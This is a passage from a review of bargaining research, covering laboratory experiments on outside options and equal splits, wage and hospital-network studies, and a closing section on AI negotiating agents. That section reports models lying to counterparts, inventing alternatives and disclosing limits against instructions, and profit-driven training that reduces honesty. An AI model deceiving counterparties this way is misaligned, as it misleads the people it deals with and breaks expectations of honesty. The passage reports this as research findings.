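Not every kind of concern for others would explain this. Suppose two parties have disagreement payoffs of 30 and 0, and each values the other's money half as much as its own. Nash's solution is still 65 and 35, because each also cares about what the other would get if talks broke down. A dislike of unequal shares is a better explanation because it can keep the parties at 50 and 50 when their alternatives differ only a little, so that small improvements in an alternative have no effect.

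Anbarci and Feltovich have since become more cautious about the explanation. In the 2017 paper, they don't favor either fairness or focal points. A focal point, another of Schelling's ideas, is an outcome that stands out, so each side expects the other to choose it. An equal split could be attractive because it seems fair or because it is a focal point.

### When an equal split costs somebody money

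If the attraction of an equal split makes bargainers respond less to their alternatives, they should respond more when an equal split would give one of them less than no deal would. Anbarci and Feltovich tested this with 176 participants at the University of Aberdeen, who bargained in pairs over £10. Before each round, participants spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers. Each correct string added 15p to their disagreement payoff, the amount they would receive if the pair failed to agree. Half of the participants received shorter strings, which made it likely that the two members of a pair would have different disagreement payoffs. In about a quarter of pairs, one person had a disagreement payoff above £5 and would have lost money by agreeing to an equal split.

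The table gives the combined response in the deals that people reached. Nash's formula predicts 1 in every case.

| | Both gain from an equal split | One loses from an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Demand game | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Unstructured game | 0.68 | 0.87 |

Only the last figure is statistically compatible with the full predicted response. Participants responded fully to their alternatives only when they could exchange proposals and an equal split was no longer acceptable to both sides.

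When splitting equally would have cost one party money, equal splits fell from 54% to 5% of deals in the demand game and from 42% to 8% in the unstructured game.

The outside option principle also predicts a combined response of 1 when a bargainer's disagreement payoff is above £5, so the 0.87 doesn't show that Nash's division is the right one. Under that principle, she receives exactly her disagreement payoff and no share of the surplus. Her result therefore rises by £1 for each extra £1 of that payoff and doesn't depend on the other side's disagreement payoff.

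Alternatives have less influence in the demand game because each person has to guess what the other will ask for. Suppose the disagreement payoffs are £4 and £1. The stronger party could demand the £6.50 that Nash's formula gives, but if the other asks for £5, the demands clash and the stronger party gets only £4, instead of the £5 she would have got by asking for £5. An equal split is the easiest outcome for two people to expect of each other, so it is the safest demand. When they can exchange proposals, they can test a less equal division without immediately risking the whole deal.

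The bargaining format also affects how often pairs agree. They reached a deal 62% of the time in the demand game and 80% of the time in the unstructured game. The disagreement payoffs always added up to less than £10, so some deal would always have made both players better off. Every failure was therefore an impasse, even though neither player had a private limit to hide. The failures in the demand game resemble Schelling's example of binding letters that cross in the post. Those in the unstructured game are harder to explain with models in which fully informed parties always agree.

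Other experiments suggest that people are especially drawn to exactly equal splits. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 2001 study by Güth and colleagues in which one person could demand either 85% of a sum or one other percentage, and a second person could accept or refuse. People chose 85% much less often when the other option was exactly 50% than when it was 45% or 55%. If they had simply wanted a roughly fair division, all three alternatives should have appealed to them about equally.

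People sometimes split money equally even when one of them loses by it. In a 1982 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, one person in each pair would typically receive about 80% of the sum if they made no deal. Many pairs still split it equally, so the stronger person accepted far less than they could have had by refusing. These pairs bargained face to face and had to sign a record of the agreement together. Anbarci and Feltovich's participants bargained anonymously through computers, which probably made it easier to insist on an advantage.

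The size of the response depends heavily on the setting. In a 1993 experiment with alternating offers, Kahn and Murnighan varied the parties' patience, the risk of breakdown and the second mover's outside option, among other things. Behaviour changed by 48% to 88% of the predicted amount, depending on whether the researchers looked at opening demands or final payoffs, and on which party they looked at. In 2007, Fischer and colleagues found about three quarters of the predicted response in a demand game that let each person name a fallback demand in case their more ambitious demands clashed. A fallback demand makes a clash less dangerous, which may be why the response was stronger than in the ordinary demand game.

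People may also misjudge how strong their bargaining position is. In *A Bargaining Experiment with Asymmetric Institutions and Preferences*, Kamm and Houba (2018) studied bargaining over things that could not be divided into arbitrary shares. Their participants did not fully understand how differences between the parties altered bargaining power. A disadvantage that follows from the rules of the talks is harder to see than a sum of money on the screen, and even a selfish party will not use an advantage it cannot see.

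### Positions that people have earned

Giving out alternatives by lottery makes their effects easy to identify, but it may make people reluctant to use them. Someone who received £4 by luck may feel less entitled to a larger share than someone who worked for the £4. An employee's outside job offer or a company's second supplier usually reflects earlier effort, so experiments that use a lottery could understate the effect of alternatives outside the laboratory.

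In 1985, Hoffman and Spitzer tested when people use a stronger bargaining position. They assigned the position either at random or to the winner of a game of skill, and varied whether the instructions made clear that using it was acceptable. Winning the game had little effect by itself. People used their advantage only when they had won it and the instructions made clear that they could, and the instructions mattered more. Even then, the stronger party received less on average than its disagreement payoff.

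Anbarci and Feltovich's participants also earned their payoffs, but still responded weakly in the demand game when an equal split was available. This suggests that earning a position changes little, though the 2017 experiment had no comparison group with unearned payoffs. Each person's position also depended partly on luck, because the strings differed in length.

*Is earned bargaining power more fully exploited?* (Feltovich, 2019) compared three groups. The first group's disagreement payoffs depended on performance in a task, the second group did the same task but received random payoffs, and the third received random payoffs without doing a task. People responded more to alternatives they had earned than to random ones. The second group often responded more than the third, but this difference was usually not statistically significant. A 2017 version of the work found a significant but small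 effect of earning the position. Unearned positions can therefore explain some of people's weak response to their alternatives, but probably not most of it.

### Weak alternatives and first offers

Negotiation psychologists have studied the same question, focusing less on formulas and more on how negotiators think. Pinkley, Neale and Bennett (1994), in *The Impact of Alternatives to Settlement in Dyadic Negotiation*, examined the role of alternatives in talks between two people. Brett, Pinkley and Jackofsky (1996), in *Alternatives to Having a BATNA in Dyadic Negotiation*, separated having an alternative from two things that tend to come with it, a specific goal and confidence in one's ability. They compared all eight combinations of having or lacking these three things.

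Six of the combinations improved individual results. An alternative combined with a goal or with confidence also gave negotiators a larger percentage of what the pair earned, but more of these talks ended without a deal. A negotiator with an alternative and a goal has less to lose by refusing an offer and has a definite target to hold out for. In the theory of private limits, a better alternative likewise makes an ambitious demand worth the extra risk that the other side will refuse.

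In these studies, having an alternative is an advantage, though it may carry a risk of impasse. *Anchors weigh more than power* (Schaerer, Swaab and Galinsky, 2015) found that a poor alternative can be a disadvantage from the start. Most people would not expect this. Of 101 people the researchers asked online, 92% said they would rather have an unattractive alternative than none when negotiating over a job.

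The proposed explanation is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen. A negotiator with a $2 offer in hand may start thinking of the item as worth about $2. Someone with no offer feels less powerful but has no low number to pull her estimate down.

In the first experiment, 288 people imagined selling a used CD and named an opening price. Some had no other offer, while others had an offer of $2 or $8. The average opening prices and feelings of power (rated from 1 to 7) were as follows.

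| Other offer | Opening price | Feeling of power |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7.61 | 4.80 |
| $2 | $4.57 | 5.25 |
| $8 | $11.02 | 5.75 |

Although they felt weaker, people without another offer asked for about two thirds more than those with an offer of $2. The difference was about 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment.

The second experiment gave everybody more information. The 185 people in the final sample imagined negotiating a salary, and all of them saw a report that similar jobs paid between $30,000 and $80,000, with an average of $60,000. People with no other job offer asked for an average of $59,610, those with a $40,000 offer asked for $54,705, and those with a $70,000 offer asked for $74,633. The $40,000 offer still lowered the opening demand compared with having no offer, but only by 8%, or about half a standard deviation. A professional negotiator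 with good market data might be affected even less.

In both experiments, people only made an opening offer and had no opponent. Schaerer and colleagues therefore had French students bargain face to face over a Starbucks mug with a retail price of €8.90, which both sides had looked up beforehand. Some sellers had already received a low offer from another buyer, who was secretly working with the researchers. Sellers with no other offer again opened higher and got better deals. Statistical analysis linked the better deals to the higher opening offers.

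The researchers analysed 42 of the 50 pairs in this experiment, excluding those who misremembered the retail price or reported an extreme offer. All 50 pairs reached an agreement, so no seller lost a deal by asking for more. In talks where a high opening offer might drive the buyer away, a seller with no alternative would have more to lose.

The disadvantage of a weak alternative also depends on what negotiators think about. In a later experiment, some negotiators with weak alternatives concentrated on their ideal price, and others on the alternative. *Negotiating with Nothing Holds Surprise Benefits*, an account by the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the first group asked for more and earned more than the second, but earned less than negotiators with no alternative. The effect also disappeared when the opponent had a strong alternative.

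A $2 offer is still at least as good as no offer, because the seller can ignore it when choosing an opening price and collect the $2 if the talks fail. She hurts herself when she uses the offer to estimate the item's value. This supports the earlier distinction between a limit and a target.

Alternatives outside the laboratory are also less certain than the fixed sums used in experiments. Research described by the University of Delaware found that people overestimate their chance of getting an unlikely alternative and present it to the other side as more likely than it is. Experiments with guaranteed payoffs leave out this error. People may rely too much on an alternative they only hope to get, even though they may make too little use of one they already have.

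### Imitating stubborn bargainers

In Abreu and Gul's theory, flexible people imitate stubborn ones, and this pretence delays agreement. The theory is hard to test in ordinary negotiations because a stubborn person and a successful imitator behave the same way. Experimenters can avoid this problem by supplying the stubborn bargainers.

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) ran the first laboratory bargaining experiment in which both sides could build a reputation. Each participant made a single demand. If the two demands were incompatible, the participants entered a war of attrition, repeatedly choosing whether to insist or give in. The results supported the idea that people understand the value of a reputation for stubbornness, and agreement was delayed, as predicted. But participants couldn't revise their demands or leave for an outside option.

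Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, added both possibilities. In their experiment, 392 students in Norway and Denmark took turns making offers to divide a sum that shrank by 10% after each round. Two flexible, selfish people should agree at once, with the proposer getting about 53%. In some sessions, participants had a 25% chance of facing a computer program that always demanded 70% and never accepted less. They knew how common these programs were but not whether they were facing one.

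In half of the sessions with stubborn programs, a party could also end the talks, and each side then received a third of the sum. Compte and Jehiel's theory predicts that this option will stop the imitation, because a third is more than the 30% that a stubborn demand leaves for the other side.

The prediction was largely correct. Without the outside option, 45% of participants' opening demands were for exactly 70%, compared with 13% when the option was available. These figures and those below exclude the first three games of each session, when people were still learning. The experimenters assigned 96 people to each condition, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

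The outside option changed opening demands only when people knew what a stubborn opponent would ask for. In sessions without the programs, 11% of participants demanded more than two thirds when nobody could leave, and 10% when they could. Heggedal and colleagues suggest that these participants had no shared idea of what a stubborn person would demand. Someone imitating a stubborn type needs the other side to recognise that type, and a demand for 70% is weak evidence of stubbornness if one opponent expects stubborn people to ask for 60% and another expects 80%. This makes the theory harder to apply to a company or government with no established reputation.

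Some participants seemed to be stubborn of their own accord. Between 10% and 13% demanded more than two thirds even where this was unlikely to work, and they kept doing so in later games. Heggedal and colleagues treat them as genuinely stubborn but acknowledge that some may have been confused. In sessions with neither programs nor outside options, half of those who opened with such a demand made another if the game reached their next turn. Earlier experiments had found similar behavior. In the one by Binmore and colleagues, for example, some people refused an offer and then proposed a division that would have left them with less.

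If these estimates are right, about a third of participants in the sessions without an outside option were flexible people pretending to be stubborn. This imitation changed little when the researchers severely restricted the demands people could make. It also changed little when they revealed after each game whether the opponent had been a person or a program, although this might have embarrassed imitators.

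The outside option also reduced delay, with or without the programs. When both sides were people and could leave, they agreed immediately in just over 60% of games, and the proposer got an average of 53%, as the theory predicts. But the parties' combined earnings were no higher than without the option, because too many of them used it.

The responder left at once in 18% of the games between people in sessions with the programs, and in 16% of the games in sessions without them. Most responders who left had received a very greedy demand, but some turned down more than the third of the sum they got by leaving. When a person leaves instead of accepting 40%, they lose about 7 percentage points and the other side loses about 27. Together they lose a third of the sum, roughly as much as they would by arguing for four rounds. So an option that prevents several rounds of delay can still reduce the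 total the two sides receive if it makes people more likely to leave.

Heggedal and colleagues attribute the excessive departures mainly to a dislike of unfair shares. This motive can help or hinder agreement. In Anbarci and Feltovich's experiments, a preference for equal shares may have kept a stronger party from claiming as much as it could, and equal splits gave many pairs an easy way to agree. In Heggedal and colleagues' study, it made some people walk away from deals that were better for them than leaving. An outside option protects a party from unreasonable demands, but it also makes it easier for that party to punish them by leaving.

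### Bargaining when power is about to shift

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, the political scientist Dustin Tingley (2011) tested the theory of shifting power. His participants divided resources repeatedly while their bargaining strength changed. He varied the chance of future rounds and found that a higher chance led to more wasteful outcomes.

Repeated games usually produce the opposite result, because people cooperate in order to benefit from later cooperation. When power is shifting, a longer future also increases what the declining side stands to lose. Suppose the two states in the earlier example share their income of 100 a year for only two years. Fighting at once would be worth 0.5 × 200 − 10 = 90 to the declining state, and its rival could keep the peace by offering it the first year's 100. Over three years, fighting is worth 140 and the most the rival can credibly offer is still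 100, so the declining state fights.

Tingley's experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how often it causes real wars. A student in the experiment knows the rules that will make her weaker in the next round, while a government has to judge whether its rival will overtake it and how the rival would use its strength. Still, the result means that a long relationship isn't always a safeguard. A side that expects to lose its leverage can have more reason to refuse a deal now if it faces many more years of bargaining.

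## Measurements from wages and health insurance

Bargainers in laboratory experiments play for a few pounds. People negotiating a salary and hospitals negotiating prices have income at stake, and many have negotiated before. Studies of these negotiations can therefore show whether alternatives and commitments matter when the stakes are real. But no experimenter assigns the alternatives, so researchers have to infer them, which is difficult. For example, a programmer with several job offers is probably good at her work, so her employer might pay her well even without them.

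Caldwell and Danieli (2024) built an index of German workers' options from the range of jobs that similar people hold, allowing for skills and commuting costs. They found that differences in options explain 20% of the earnings gap between men and women. The index measures which jobs a worker could plausibly get, but not whether she has an offer or whether her employer knows about it.

Failed talks are also hard to see, because an employee who asked for a raise and didn't get one looks the same in payroll records as one who never asked. The most convincing studies use events that change people's alternatives without changing how productive they are in their current jobs.

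### Higher unemployment benefits in Austria

Many economic models treat unemployment as an employee's alternative to her job. If they are right, higher unemployment benefits should raise wages even for people who never claim them. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, 2020) tested this with four Austrian reforms, in 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001. Each reform raised benefits for people in one earnings range but not for those in a neighbouring range. The 1985 reform, for example, raised the maximum benefit by 29%, which helped only higher earners. Austria suits this test because employees who quit can claim benefits after 28 days. In the United States, people who quit are generally ineligible, so higher benefits there do little for someone considering quitting.

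Jäger and colleagues predicted the effect on wages with a version of Nash's formula that allows the two sides to have unequal bargaining power. Earlier studies had found that workers get only about 10% of the gain when their firm becomes more productive. If workers get 10% of the surplus, their wages must be close to the value of their alternative, and improving that alternative by $1 should raise the wage by 90 cents.

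An extra $1 of benefits improves the alternative by less than $1, because a typical worker who loses or leaves her job spends only 10.4% of the following years on benefits. For most of the remaining time she has a new job, but higher benefits should raise her wage there too. If x is the effect on wages of an extra $1 of benefits, and she is always either on benefits or in work,

x = 0.9 × (0.104 + 0.896x),

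which gives x = 0.48. Allowing for periods when she has neither work nor benefits lowers the prediction to 24 cents.

The actual effect was close to zero. In the most detailed comparison, between workers at the same firm, wages changed by −0.7 cents per extra dollar of benefits after one year (95% confidence interval about −3.1 to 1.7) and by −1.4 cents after two years (about −6.1 to 3.3). Even 3.3 cents is far below 24 cents, and it would fit the formula only if workers got about three quarters of the surplus, which contradicts the evidence that they get about a tenth.

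Wages should respond more for people who are likely to spend longer on benefits. Jäger and colleagues divided workers by the share of time they could expect to spend on benefits after leaving their jobs, from about 2% to nearly 20%. The predicted effect rose from 15 cents to more than 60 cents, but the estimates were near zero in every group.

### Why wages didn't respond

Ignorance of benefit levels is an unlikely explanation. In a 2006 survey, Austrian employees expected benefits to replace 64% of their income on average, and actual recipients got 65%. Slow adjustment doesn't explain the result well either, since there was no effect even after two years, or at firms where pay varies more from year to year.

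Collective bargaining is a more serious possibility, because union agreements cover about 95% of Austrian workers. But these agreements mostly set minimum wages, and manufacturing firms paid on average over 20% more than the minimum. Jäger and colleagues also checked whether wages rose at firms where many employees had gained better benefits. They found an effect of 4 to 7 cents, which could be due to chance. They could rule out an effect above 16 cents.

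Another explanation is that employees who want a raise may threaten to leave for another job rather than for unemployment, and higher benefits don't strengthen that threat. Benefits should matter more for people who have just been unemployed and have no other offer. Yet Jäger and colleagues found no clear increase in wages for people hired out of unemployment. These estimates are much less precise, with standard errors of 14 to 23 cents, so they cannot rule out a moderate effect.

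Perhaps neither side seriously considers ending the relationship. In a model Robert Hall and Paul Milgrom proposed in 2008, the employer and the worker threaten only to prolong the talks, which limits the effect of unemployment benefits on the wage.

Finally, many employers post a wage instead of bargaining, and applicants take it or look elsewhere. Jäger and colleagues cite surveys of American workers and German employers in which posting and bargaining were about equally important. But posting doesn't fully explain why higher benefits didn't raise wages, because a posted wage must be high enough to attract unemployed people, and higher benefits make them harder to attract. Higher benefits also had no effect on wages among men and white-collar workers, who are more likely to bargain.

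### News from former coworkers

*Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages* (Caldwell and Harmon, 2019) used monthly Danish records from 2008 to 2016 to study jobs at other firms as an alternative in wage bargaining. People often hear about jobs from former colleagues, so Caldwell and Harmon identified everyone each worker had worked with in the past three years who was now at a different firm. The median worker had 60 such contacts. When the firms employing a worker's contacts expand, she is more likely to hear about the new jobs than a coworker with different contacts.

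Ten additional new positions at the contacts' firms raised a worker's chance of changing jobs that month by 15%. About 1% of workers change jobs in a given month, so the chance rose from roughly 1% to 1.15%. Nearly all the extra moves were to firms where the worker knew somebody. The same ten positions raised average earnings by about $50 over the year.

Gains varied widely around that average, because most people got no raise. If all the gains went to people who renegotiated because of the news, their base pay rose by about 11%. Caldwell and Harmon think this figure is probably too high, since people who expect a chance to renegotiate are more likely to look for information.

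The results could be misleading if firms were expanding because the worker's skills had become more valuable, since her pay would then have risen without any news. But the effect remained when Caldwell and Harmon compared people in the same occupation at the same firm. They also looked at people who became the worker's coworkers only later. These people probably had similar skills but could not yet pass on news, and growth at their firms made no significant difference to her pay.

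Workers who stayed at their firms gained about a fifth as much as those who moved. The stayers would have gained nothing if employers never renegotiated, and as much as the movers if wages simply followed the market price of skills. This suggests that some employers renegotiate and others don't. The effect on professionals was twice that on technicians and nearly five times that on the least skilled workers.

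*Wage Posting or Wage Bargaining?*, a study of people with two jobs, found a similar difference. When the second job began paying more, workers in the top quarter of the wage distribution got a raise in their main job and were no more likely to leave it. Those in the bottom quarter got no significant raise and left more often. Overall, the effect on wages was small.

### Asking the firms and the workers

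Surveys can record offers and refusals that payroll data miss. For *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market* (2025), Caldwell, Haegele and Heining surveyed 772 German firms and nearly 10,000 workers and linked their answers to official wage records. They counted a firm as bargaining if it would pay two people differently for the same position even though it considered them equally productive. By this definition, 78% of the firms' employees were in positions where bargaining was possible. Bargaining was most common for managers and least common for people starting their careers.

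A typical firm could adjust pay by only 3% for new entrants to the labour market, 7% for experienced staff and 13% for managers. Within the same occupation and workplace, people with better outside options were more likely to ask for higher pay and to get it.

Most workers who received an outside offer turned it down and stayed, sometimes after several rounds of talks with the other firm. Caldwell and colleagues note that this is to be expected if neither side knows how good the other's alternatives are. Not all of these refusals were impasses in the sense used here, because many workers may have been better off staying, especially if their employer had matched the offer.

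A good alternative may also be useless to someone who doesn't bring it up. *Outside Job Opportunities and the Gender Gap in Pay* (Fredriksson, Gülümser and Hensvik, 2025) found that better outside opportunities in Sweden were associated with faster wage growth for men who stayed in their jobs, but not for women. Women's opportunities were as good as men's, and women were about as likely to move. Fredriksson and colleagues attribute the difference to how men and women negotiate, which Nash's formula does not take into account.

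### How the results fit together

Under the outside option principle, an alternative matters only if its holder would otherwise do worse. This could explain why job offers raise wages but unemployment benefits don't. Suppose an employee earns $4,000 a month and is worth $5,000 to her firm. Her employer can ignore an increase in benefits from $2,200 to $2,500, or an offer of $3,800 from a similar firm, because neither makes quitting attractive. If the offer is $4,300, her employer has to match it or lose her. If it is $5,200, she leaves, because matching it would take more than she is worth to the firm.

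This also fits the Danish finding that pay rose for workers whose news about jobs was in the best 30%, while only news in the best 10% led to more moves. A rival has to offer more than a worker's current wage to get her a raise, but to hire her away it has to offer more than the most her employer would pay.

The Danish results alone don't favour this principle over Nash's formula, because a job offer would raise the wage under either. The Austrian results do make Nash's formula implausible if unemployment is the disagreement payoff. But someone who is already unemployed receives benefits while she negotiates with a new employer. Benefits are then an inside option, so the principle implies that they should affect her wage. The Austrian estimates for people hired out of unemployment don't show this effect, though they are imprecise. Wage posting may partly explain why, particularly for low-paid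 workers.

Bargainers in laboratory experiments also responded less to their alternatives than Nash's formula predicts, but the Austrian result departs further from the formula. One reason may be that few employees who ask for a raise expect to become unemployed if their employer refuses.

### Leaving a hospital out

American health insurers negotiate prices with hospitals, and many plans cover only the hospitals in their network. In *Equilibrium Provider Networks*, Ho and Lee (2019) studied how an insurer can get lower prices by committing to leave some hospitals out of its network.

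Suppose a plan would lose $100m in value if it covered no children's hospital, and that either of two hospitals could treat its patients at a cost of $40m. If the insurer could deal only with hospital A, the two would split the $60m surplus equally, at a price of $70m. Now suppose the insurer can replace A with hospital B, which is worth $10m less to its members. B would accept as little as $40m, leaving the insurer a gain of $50m. A therefore has to offer the insurer at least that much, so its price falls to $50m.

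In Ho and Lee's model, a hospital gets the lower of these two prices. If B were worth $45m less than A, the insurer would gain only $15m by switching, compared with $30m from paying A the original $70m, so the threat to switch would not lower A's price. The model applies the outside option principle and builds on the work of Binmore, Shaked and Sutton.

The insurer also needs a commitment. Once it has signed with A, it might attract more members by adding B. If both hospitals expect this, B has no reason to offer a very low price to get in, and A needn't fear losing its place. The insurer can use one hospital to bargain down the other's price only if both believe it will sign with just one. It therefore commits to a limited number of partners, rather than to a price as in Schelling's examples, and this makes the excluded hospital a credible alternative.

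Ho and Lee applied the model to 2004 data from CalPERS, which arranged health insurance for more than a million people, mainly California's public employees and their families. That June, one of its insurers, Blue Shield, asked the state regulator for permission to drop 38 expensive hospitals, and the regulator allowed it to drop 24. Using records of hospital admissions, payments and enrolment, Ho and Lee estimated how patients in 12 regional markets would react to different hospital networks, and then simulated the resulting prices.

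If Blue Shield had chosen its most profitable networks, hospital prices would have been about 12% lower on average, and 30% lower in some markets, than if it had to cover every major hospital system. It would have excluded at least one system in two thirds of the markets, mainly to get lower prices from the others.

These figures come from simulations, so they depend on the bargaining model as well as the data. But the model predicted the number and type of hospitals that Blue Shield tried to drop reasonably well, while the standard model does not easily explain why the insurer would drop any. There is also more direct evidence that narrow networks save money. Ho and Lee cite a 2016 study in which Gruber and McKnight found that limited-network plans for public employees in Massachusetts cut medical spending by almost 40%, partly through lower prices and partly because patients used less care.

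Failed talks are easier to see in health insurance than in wage bargaining, because patients lose access to their hospitals. For example, Grady Health System in Georgia left the network of the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield in November 2014 and returned the following April. Ho and Lee interpret such episodes as a sign that insurers switch between hospitals during negotiations.

The commitment can reduce the total gains even when it works, because some patients lose a hospital they value. In half of the markets, the network with the largest total benefit included every major system. But consumers as a group often preferred a narrower network, because the insurer passed on some of its savings through lower premiums. In the Sacramento area, a rule requiring Blue Shield to cover every major system would have been worth up to $70 a year per person in some neighbourhoods and cost up to $40 in others.

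## Experiments with AI agents as negotiators

Researchers can also run bargaining experiments on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The experimenter gives each agent written instructions, called a prompt, that describe its role, its payoffs and what happens if the talks fail. As in laboratory experiments with people, the experimenter knows what every deal is worth, but can repeat the talks thousands of times. For *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen paid about $1,000 for 1,280 negotiations by commercial models, including the cost of having another model rate them for honesty.

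The results also have practical uses, since such agents are beginning to negotiate for people and firms, who bear the loss if an agent gives too much away. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent whose developers tested it with real sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) notes that businesses already use agents for sales and customer support.

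### Keeping to a limit

Recent models rarely accept a deal worse than no deal when their prompt states the limit as a number. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,800 price negotiations each, using a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. Every model negotiated against the same rule-based program, so differences in the results came from the models. In 600 of the negotiations, no price suited both sides. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, never made a deal in these cases, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one.

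This shows that the models can keep to a reservation value, but it doesn't show that they can work one out. The prompt gave each agent its limit, and leaving was worth zero to both sides, so no agent had to value a rival offer or remember to add the cost of switching suppliers.

AI agents are more likely to accept a price worse than their own limit when they face a strong opponent. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025: o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Every pair negotiated over the same 600 products, 200 of which had no zone of agreement. For those 200 products, buyers paid more than their limit at most 0.4% of the time, and sellers accepted less than theirs from 0% (o3) to 2.3% (GPT-4.1) of the time. But when the buyer was o3, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 11.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. The prompts told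 every agent to recall its limit and calculate its gain before each decision, so agents without these instructions might do worse.

Limits are also harder to keep when a deal has several terms. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) adapted business-school exercises, such as a job offer with a salary, a bonus and a starting date, and collected more than 25,000 negotiations between models. For each of the 13 models they compared, most of them from 2025, between 95% and 100% of deals were at least as good as the agent's BATNA. Four models scored below 99%: ERNIE-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok-3. Nearly all their bad deals came from exercises with several terms, and the same four were the least accurate at calculation. GPT-4.1's calculations were correct only 5% of the time, compared with 100% for GPT-5.2. Zhu and colleagues suspect a bias toward closing deals, but these models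 may instead have miscalculated what the deals were worth.

The high scores partly reflect how Zhu and colleagues chose the models. In an earlier screening, 232 models each played six rounds of an exercise in which the two sides' requirements were incompatible. Only 149 walked away every time, so more than a third agreed at least once to a deal that one side should have refused.

### Getting a good price

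An agent can respect its limit and still bargain badly. In TERMS-Bench, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the possible deals but captured only 52% of the surplus. GPT-5.5 captured 61% and Claude Opus 4.6 69%. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, captured 19%, less than a simple program that conceded 30% of the remaining distance to its limit in each round.

All 13 models captured less of the surplus when the other side's messages gave reliable clues about how tough it was than when the messages gave few. The loss ranged from 1 to 6 percentage points and was statistically significant for nine models. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led the models to concede too much.

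Ambitious demands were less risky for AI agents than they appear to be for people, whose talks failed more often when they had both an alternative and a goal. In the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, o3 opened at three times its cost when selling. It still sold in 95.6% of the cases where a deal was possible, and captured 77% of the surplus in those deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it closed the fewest deals, 86%, and captured only 24% of the surplus. However, o3 conceded faster than any other seller after its opening offer, so its high opening price was not a commitment.

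Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5 negotiate with business students at the end of a negotiation course. In 68 sessions about the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60% of the surplus on average. In 40 sessions about a job offer, the students took 54%, but this lead could be due to chance. Newer models may do better.

### Leverage described in words

Negotiators often have to judge their leverage from facts such as a rival bidder or an urgent need to sell. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models respond to such facts. They had four small OpenAI models (o4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) each bargain with a copy of itself over the price of a house. The seller could accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. In the basic version, which each model played 100 times, the median price for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini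 was $225,000, which left the seller no gain. The median for people was $230,000.

Shah and colleagues then rewrote the prompts to give one or both sides a strong or weak bargaining position. A strong seller had another serious buyer and no reason to hurry, while a weak one needed to sell in a recession. GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in both cases. When the prompt included details of the house, GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 whether the buyer was strong or weak.

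Shah and colleagues interpret this as a failure to use leverage, but the limits were the same in every version, so Nash's formula would predict the same price each time. Only the difference in urgency gave the models a reason to settle on a different price, because in Rubinstein's theory the more patient party gets more. The rewritten prompts also gave the buyer a target of $225,000, which may explain why so many buyers opened with that offer.

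Newer evidence from TERMS-Bench contradicts the study's further conclusion that better models don't negotiate better. In that benchmark, all 12 more recent models captured at least two and a half times as much surplus as GPT-4o-mini.

### Revealed limits and invented alternatives

In the house sale, sellers using the small models GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini often disclosed their reservation value early, against their instructions. Shah and colleagues found that o4-mini invented a BATNA 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5%, compared with 3% for people.

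Later models also deceive. Zhu and colleagues had another AI model count the lies in each message, and checked a sample of its judgments against human ones. Gemini 3 Pro told about 40 lies per 100 messages, GPT-5.2 about 34 and Grok-4 about 11. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue, perhaps because the other side cannot check claims about costs or rival quotes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, told 23 lies per 100 messages when negotiating several terms and 50 when negotiating price alone.

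Miceli-Barone and colleagues studied how honest AI agents were when one side knew more than the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B each bargained with a copy of themselves over groceries 320 times. GPT-5.2 scored the agents' honesty, including in its own negotiations, on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete helpfulness. A score of 1 meant misleading but technically true, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. Agents that knew both sides' limits averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when the other side knew only its own.

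Agents that knew both sides' limits got less of the surplus than their uninformed counterparts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the buyer got 70% when only the seller knew both limits, and the seller got 68% when only the buyer did. All five models showed this pattern, although theory predicts that the informed side will do better. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed side made ambitious offers and the informed side moved toward them.

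Because each model faced only itself, this doesn't show whether a dishonest model would beat an honest one. Zhu and colleagues paired different models and found that, in deals with several terms, the side that lied more tended to get a slightly larger share of the surplus. A difference in lying of one standard deviation was associated with a share about 2 percentage points larger. This is a correlation, so the lies may not have caused the gain.

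### Training for profit

Developers can make an agent a tougher bargainer through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and the training strengthens behaviour that earned a high reward. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, this way. They set its reward to its share of the surplus, or zero if it made no deal, and didn't reward lying.

Training only the buyer lowered the average price by 45% of the surplus (45 cents if the limits were $1 and $2) in talks where the buyer knew both limits. The buyer's honesty score dropped by 0.35. Training only the seller raised the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method, and lowered the seller's honesty score by up to 0.72. With the stronger method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyers would on average have been better off with no deal.

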